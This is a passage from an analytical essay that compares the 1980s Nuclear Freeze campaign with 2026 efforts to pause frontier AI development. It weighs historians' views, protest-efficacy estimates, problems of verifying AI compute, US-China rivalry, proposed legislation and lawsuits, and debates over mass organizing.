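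Evangelista sees a broader influence on Moscow. Forsberg and her European colleagues promoted "nonoffensive defense," meaning armies that could defend their own territory but not invade anyone else's. The idea caught on in the Soviet Union under Gorbachev, and Evangelista thinks it contributed a great deal to ending the Cold War. If so, Forsberg was more important than a study of the Freeze alone suggests, but this influence came from a different proposal, which activists and scholars spread through personal contacts and not through referenda.

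SDI also got in the way of a much larger agreement. Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons at Reykjavík in October 1986, and Common Dreams' *Remembering the Missed Opportunity of Reykjavík as Nuclear Doomsday Looms* (2026) says they almost agreed to this. The talks broke down because Reagan would not confine SDI to the laboratory. If the Freeze helped bring about SDI, it may have indirectly made that agreement harder to reach. In early 1987, Gorbachev dropped his demand to link SDI to a deal on intermediate-range missiles, which cleared the way for the INF Treaty.

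### Skeptics and historians

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ever adopted a freeze, which is the simplest objection to calling the campaign a success. The movement had also faded before the treaties were signed. Peterson accepts that the movement was a serious problem for Reagan in 1982 and 1983, but says it lost its force before his reelection campaign and did not influence policy in his second term. He criticizes Wittner, who studied antinuclear movements around the world, for giving the Freeze too much credit for ending the arms race.

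Supporters can reply that proposals remain available after the protests that produced them have faded. Reagan proposed the zero option and promised deep cuts in long-range weapons in his first two years in office, and Gorbachev could respond to both later. This is a reasonable answer for the INF Treaty, although it mostly supports giving credit to the European movements. It is less convincing for START I, which was signed four years later under a different American president.

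Krauthammer thought a freeze would have been harmful if the movement had won. When he attacked the idea in 1982, and in later writing, he treated it as understandable fear rather than a workable plan. Partisan Review (1986) quotes his objections that it "would jeopardize deterrence," delay arms control and remove the leverage needed for real reductions. If a country cannot modernize its weapons, they may become easier to destroy, and an opponent that has already stopped the other side's new missiles has less reason to give up its own. The INF Treaty is good evidence for the point about leverage, since the Soviets gave up the SS-20s only after the American missiles had arrived.

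Rothman revived this criticism in December 2026, quoting Krauthammer, who called the Freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity." But Krauthammer was mainly criticizing the freeze as policy. A movement with a bad proposal can still push a government toward a better one, so even if he was right about the freeze, he could be wrong about the movement's influence.

By 2004 Krauthammer was making the larger claim that Reagan's military buildup and SDI had brought about the collapse of the Soviet empire. Evidence from von Hippel and colleagues makes the part about SDI harder to believe. Roald Sagdeev, one of Velikhov's colleagues, led studies that advised Moscow to rely on much cheaper countermeasures rather than copy the program. A threat that Moscow could counter cheaply would have put less pressure on its economy than Krauthammer implies.

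Other skeptics reject the movement's claims for different reasons. William Inboden's *The Peacemaker* (2022) credits Reagan's strategy of pressuring the Soviet Union while looking for a leader he could negotiate with. Fischer also emphasizes Reagan's choices but thinks fear of war changed them. J. Michael Hogan argues in *The Nuclear Freeze Campaign* (1994) that the movement relied on emotional, simplified appeals suited to television and won support too shallow to direct policy.

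Maar and Peterson, the historians who studied the White House most closely, agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both find that the Freeze alarmed Reagan's aides, that the aides tried to divide and outmaneuver it, and that it had lost much of its power by 1984. Maar calls the movement a victim of its own successes, while Peterson emphasizes that the arms buildup continued. The evidence that the Freeze influenced speeches, the politics of the MX missile and perhaps the timing of talks is stronger than the evidence that it was responsible for the treaties.

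### Harrison's estimates

Harrison (2023) estimated in *Efficacy of AI Activism* that protest raised the chance of "Reagan's move towards a 'nuclear freeze'" by 20 to 40 percentage points and the chance of the later treaties by 5 to 15 points. His project covered several technologies that people had tried to restrain, and he disclosed that he has taken part in AI protests.

The measure is the probability of an event with the protests minus its probability without them. If the INF Treaty had a 50 percent chance with the movement and a 40 percent chance without it, the effect would be 10 percentage points. Harrison's ranges, which he calls confidence intervals, are his judgments after a few hours of research on each case, not calculations from data.

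Harrison's original formula subtracted the probability without protests from 100 percent, as if the protests had made the event certain. A commenter, Jobst Heitzig, pointed out that an event can happen without having been certain. If a treaty had a 60 percent chance without the protests and a 65 percent chance with them, the original formula would put their effect at 40 percentage points instead of 5. Harrison agreed and changed the definition.

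A bigger problem is that Reagan opposed a freeze throughout, and he meant his proposals for reductions partly as an alternative to one. Harrison's evidence is that Reagan went from suggesting that the Soviets had manipulated the protesters to saying "I'm with you," but the order was closer to the reverse. Reagan said "I'm with you" in April 1982, and in October he told an audience in Ohio that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest supporters of the Freeze.

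An estimate of 20 to 40 points may be too low for Reagan's softer language in the spring of 1982, given the memos and the timing. The U.S. government never supported a freeze, so there is no such change to explain.

The estimate of the movement's effect on the treaties depends on how much Reagan's shift mattered. For simplicity, this calculation assumes that the movement could affect the treaties only by changing Reagan. The movement's effect on the treaties then equals its effect on Reagan multiplied by how much his shift raised the treaties' chances. The midpoints of Harrison's ranges are 30 points for the effect on Reagan and 10 points for the effect on the treaties, which implies that Reagan's shift made the treaties about 33 points more likely. If Gorbachev would have reached similar agreements with an unchanged Reagan, that figure would be near zero, and so would the movement's effect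 on the treaties.

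## How far the nuclear case resembles AI

Even a campaign that had won a nuclear freeze would be a poor guide for AI if the two technologies differ in ways that determine whether a halt can work. Harrison noted in 2023 that both grew out of young sciences and pose catastrophic risks. But different people build them for different reasons, which affects almost everything a campaign would have to do.

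### Who would have to stop

The Freeze needed the American and Soviet governments to agree. Each ran its own weapons program, so an agreement between their leaders could have ended the race between them. Britain, France and China also had nuclear weapons, but far fewer. Frontier AI, by contrast, comes from private companies in several countries. An American president who wanted to stop them would probably need a new law, and then an agreement with China, whose companies would otherwise continue.

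Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model or train it further, and no government can recall the copies.

A supporter of a pause can answer that very few firms supply the chips for frontier training, and that a pause would apply to future models, not existing ones, just as the Freeze would have left some 50,000 warheads in place. That answer is fair if the danger comes from future systems, but it is weaker for open-weight models. People can keep improving a published model, while the Freeze would have barred both militaries from modernizing the weapons they kept.

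Private developers give campaigners a target the Freeze never had. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems. They also say the threat from each company's models has forced them to divert resources from other work.

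State governments have also gone to court. Florida sued OpenAI in June and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that after this request OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Florida may not have caused the pause, but it shows that a developer can stop without waiting for a treaty, much as Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests in 1985 without waiting for Reagan.

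Like Irreplaceable's own demand, the nonprofits' lawsuit would bring about only a unilateral halt, even if it succeeded completely. A California judge can give orders to five American companies but not to their Chinese competitors.

### What stopping would cost

Warheads had no consumers. Contractors and their workers stood to lose from a freeze, but no household would have missed the warheads. More than a billion people use AI, and investors expect many more to pay for it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026 and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market, as Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

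Some of the industry's money already goes into politics. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI executives and venture capitalists, claims to have raised $140 million.

A commenter on Harrison's post raised this problem, writing that none of its cases had involved corporations willing to spend potentially tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that policymakers saw as uniquely important to competitiveness. The commenter thought AI was more like the railroads.

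Harrison replied that what companies could spend on lobbying differs from what they do spend, and that other industries had also had much to lose. In 2010 Germany extended the lives of its nuclear power plants, which was expected to bring energy companies about €73 billion in extra profits. After the Fukushima accident and mass protests the next year, the government reversed course, and some of the companies sued for billions. Biotechnology companies lost a similar fight over genetically modified crops. Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998, yet Europe approved no new modified crops from 1999 to 2002. Harrison conceded that AI may matter more strategically than any of these.

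Germany could close its reactors without asking anyone else to close theirs, and European governments could refuse genetically modified seeds while American farmers planted them. Shoppers also lost little when modified crops stayed out, because they got little from them. The two cases are good evidence that public pressure can beat a rich industry, but much weaker evidence that it can do so when a rival country stands to gain.

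AI's users may lose less from a pause on new models than it seems, because they could keep the models they have. Investors who have paid for models that don't exist yet would lose more. So might patients, because a pause could delay treatments, which a freeze on warheads would not have done. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

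### What inspectors could check

The arms control treaties of the 1970s limited missile launchers partly because satellites could count them. Seismometers could detect underground test explosions, and in 1986 American scientists took their own instruments to Kazakhstan to show how well this worked. Factories were harder to monitor, so the INF Treaty let inspectors visit missile bases and keep watch outside one missile plant in each country.

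Inspectors could monitor AI's physical infrastructure in much the same way. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, in buildings that draw as much power as a city. Inspectors could track the chips from the factory, look for data centers from above, and check electricity use on site.

The same AI chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, whereas a missile silo has only one use. Counting chips would therefore show how much training was possible, but not whether any was happening. To find out, inspectors would need to know what the machines were computing. They could ask a developer for records of a training run and repeat a small sample to see whether the results matched. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips could serve customers but not train a large model together. Both methods require access to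 machines that hold trade secrets and perhaps military secrets.

The tools for verifying what data centers do are not ready. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, August 2026) describes a small group of engineers still developing them. josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026) surveys a broader set of methods and combines several in a scenario that begins after a "warning shot," an AI disaster serious enough to make governments act. Starting there makes sense, because neither government has much reason to open its data centers sooner.

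In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The seismic stations of 1986 are a good precedent, since two hostile countries allowed measurements that spared each from relying on the other's word. The closest AI equivalent so far is probably *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which Chinese and Western researchers wrote together. It draws lessons from past cooperation and discusses the uses and limits of verification. In 1986, though, the scientists had installed instruments within about two months of their first workshop.

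Most of these checks would not catch improvements in algorithms. If better methods halved the computing power needed to train a given model each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 after three years, and a treaty that capped training runs at 50,000 chips would no longer prevent it. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap. Nuclear designers could also improve weapons on paper, but they had little confidence in a new design until they had tested it, and other countries could detect the seismic waves from a test. An AI researcher can try out an idea on a few chips and take it to another company in a notebook.

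Supporters of a pause can reply that many ideas work on small models but fail on large ones, so a cap on large training runs would still slow research. That seems right, but a slowdown falls short of the halt they are asking for. Inspectors could plausibly confirm that nobody is doing a very large training run, but not that all work to improve AI has stopped.

### Who is ahead

Reagan said in 1982 that a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage. The usual objection to an AI pause is almost the reverse, that the United States would give up its lead. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Donald Trump said the country was "leading now over China by a lot" and would stay ahead. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Trump has also said he is open to more guardrails, but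 he has mostly left AI companies to police themselves.

Trump's objection is a valid argument against a unilateral pause. But if both countries stopped, the United States would keep its lead, so a president who believes he is ahead has less to fear from a mutual halt than Reagan did.

China would then object, as Reagan did, that a freeze would leave it behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The Soviet Union refused a partial freeze in 1964 for the same reason. Salib also argues that Washington must be prepared to use threats to get a mutual deal. China's government says it favors international rules. Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI in July 2025, but the next month the government published a plan to spread AI through the Chinese economy by 2030.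 Neither the proposal nor the plan amounts to support for a halt.

AI was on the agenda when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026. Before the visit, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) warned against expecting a slowdown but did not rule one out.

Support for an American campaign to slow AI might still fall, as support for the Freeze did, if pollsters' questions supposed that the other side would come out ahead. In an AP-NORC poll from early October 2026, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly. The 64 percent is a little below support for the Freeze in 1982, and it measures only how people feel about the speed of AI development.

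### Allies in Congress and in the companies

When Harrison studied AI protests in 2023, he thought their main weakness was a lack of political allies. Few policymakers saw AI as an existential risk, and it was unclear whether any of them supported a pause.

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. The bill defines this as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules. After that, companies would submit their plans before development and need approval before release. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that violators could face up to 20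 years in prison.

The bill goes further than the 1983 freeze resolution, which was not binding, but it starts with less support. Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats won back Congress in November, which improves the bill's chances of a hearing, but it still needs a president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Sanders compared the task to Reagan's decision to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Gorbachev. He was praising Reagan's judgment rather than the marchers of 1982. His bill would direct the new department to pursue international agreements, but the American pause would not wait for them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, had objected to pausing before such agreements are in place.

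Other potential allies are cautious. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach." Seven weeks later his group joined the lawsuit to stop five companies from developing new models. Either the Alliance changed its mind or it sees a lawsuit as a way to apply pressure. In both cases, who supports a pause and who opposes it is still changing.

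The most surprising allies of a pause work for the AI companies. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, and Amodei wrote in September that developers "must slow the pace" of improvement. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably. The Freeze had the support of retired admirals and a former CIA director, but Amodei still runs one of the companies that a pause would stop.

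Amodei's pacing, however, would slow AI development without pausing it. He expects progress to "still seem fast" and warns that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed outside testing and government power to block risky training, but opposed a general pause. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wanted to slow.

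The Freeze's history gives pause advocates a more specific reason to worry about pacing. In 1983 the "build-down" let members of Congress support arms control and new missiles at once, and moderates backed it. Pacing could similarly let politicians respond to public concern without stopping anyone. It could also be a better policy than a pause, since inspectors could check a testing requirement more easily than a halt to all progress. Whether pacing would be a way to avoid acting or a better policy depends on whether the law would ever make a company stop.

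### Skeptics of mass organizing

Some people who take AI risk seriously don't want a mass movement. Anton Leicht argued in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025 that one would probably do more harm than good. He says useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology, while movements commit to specific demands and treat a change of course as betrayal. A campaign built a few years earlier around a pause at GPT-4's level, or a fixed limit on training computation, would have been unworkable by 2025.

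The Freeze campaign kept the same demand for more than three years, which helped people understand it. When organizers switched to asking Congress to suspend funding, they lost supporters, as Leicht would predict. A demand as broad as "pause frontier AI" might hold up better than a numerical limit, because experts could revise the definition of "frontier" without changing the slogan.

Leicht also expects more popular causes to take over. People will join because of jobs, data centers or dislike of tech companies, and politicians can satisfy them with laws that do little about catastrophic risk. Irreplaceable is more exposed to this than the Freeze was because it already campaigns on several of those issues.

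Organizers answer that they have no choice. Existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll that Transformer cites. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that organized constituencies will shape the result. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit on AI risk, wants to "take side roads to get to the destination." Working through insiders has also had mixed results. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI among the successes of that approach, but Trump rescinded the order.

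Leicht also objects that politicians discount support that looks manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he thinks they did so because public opposition seemed genuine. If wealthy donors build a movement, officials may dismiss even the people who would have objected anyway. This is a good reason for groups to be open about their funding, but a weaker reason not to organize, since Reagan accused the Freeze of being manipulated even though local volunteers in Massachusetts won its first victories.

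Leicht also worries that extreme protesters will discredit moderate experts. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and the man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Research on other movements suggests that radicals can help moderates when the public can tell them apart, but Leicht doubts the public could do so here because the groups are likely to share funders. He would rather see narrow organizations, such as youth groups working on child safety or artists on copyright. Those groups could win useful laws, but they seem unlikely to win a pause.

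### Seven years and eight months

Forsberg published her Call in April 1980, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty seven years and eight months later, in December 1987. Irreplaceable launched in August 2026 and wants federal legislation by January 1, 2030, which gives it about three years and five months. At the Freeze campaign's pace, the first treaty would come in April 2034 for Irreplaceable and in January 2031 for PauseAI, which started in May 2023.

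These dates favor the AI groups because they are based on counting the treaty as the Freeze's achievement. Over a period about as long as Irreplaceable's timeline, the Freeze achieved only a nonbinding resolution in the House.

Missiles changed slowly enough for diplomats to keep up. The SS-20s that Gorbachev agreed to give up in 1987 were much the same missiles that the Soviet Union had begun fielding ten years earlier. AI changes faster. As recently as April 2019, OpenAI's best language model was GPT-2, which often became incoherent within a page.

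Whether 2034 would be too late depends on which forecast is right. Amodei's forecast of five to ten years to cure most major diseases would end between 2031 and 2036, so systems that powerful could arrive before a treaty that followed the Freeze's schedule. Other people concerned about AI risk think superintelligence could still be several decades away. In that case, even a movement as slow as British abolitionism, which took 20 years to end the slave trade, might succeed in time.

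Campaigns can also speed up suddenly. European activists had questioned genetically modified crops since the 1980s without much effect. Public opposition rose sharply after 1996, around the time of the mad cow scare and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which involved modified crops. By 1999 Europe had stopped approving new ones. Harrison concluded that the earlier organizing mattered because activists were ready when people began to worry.
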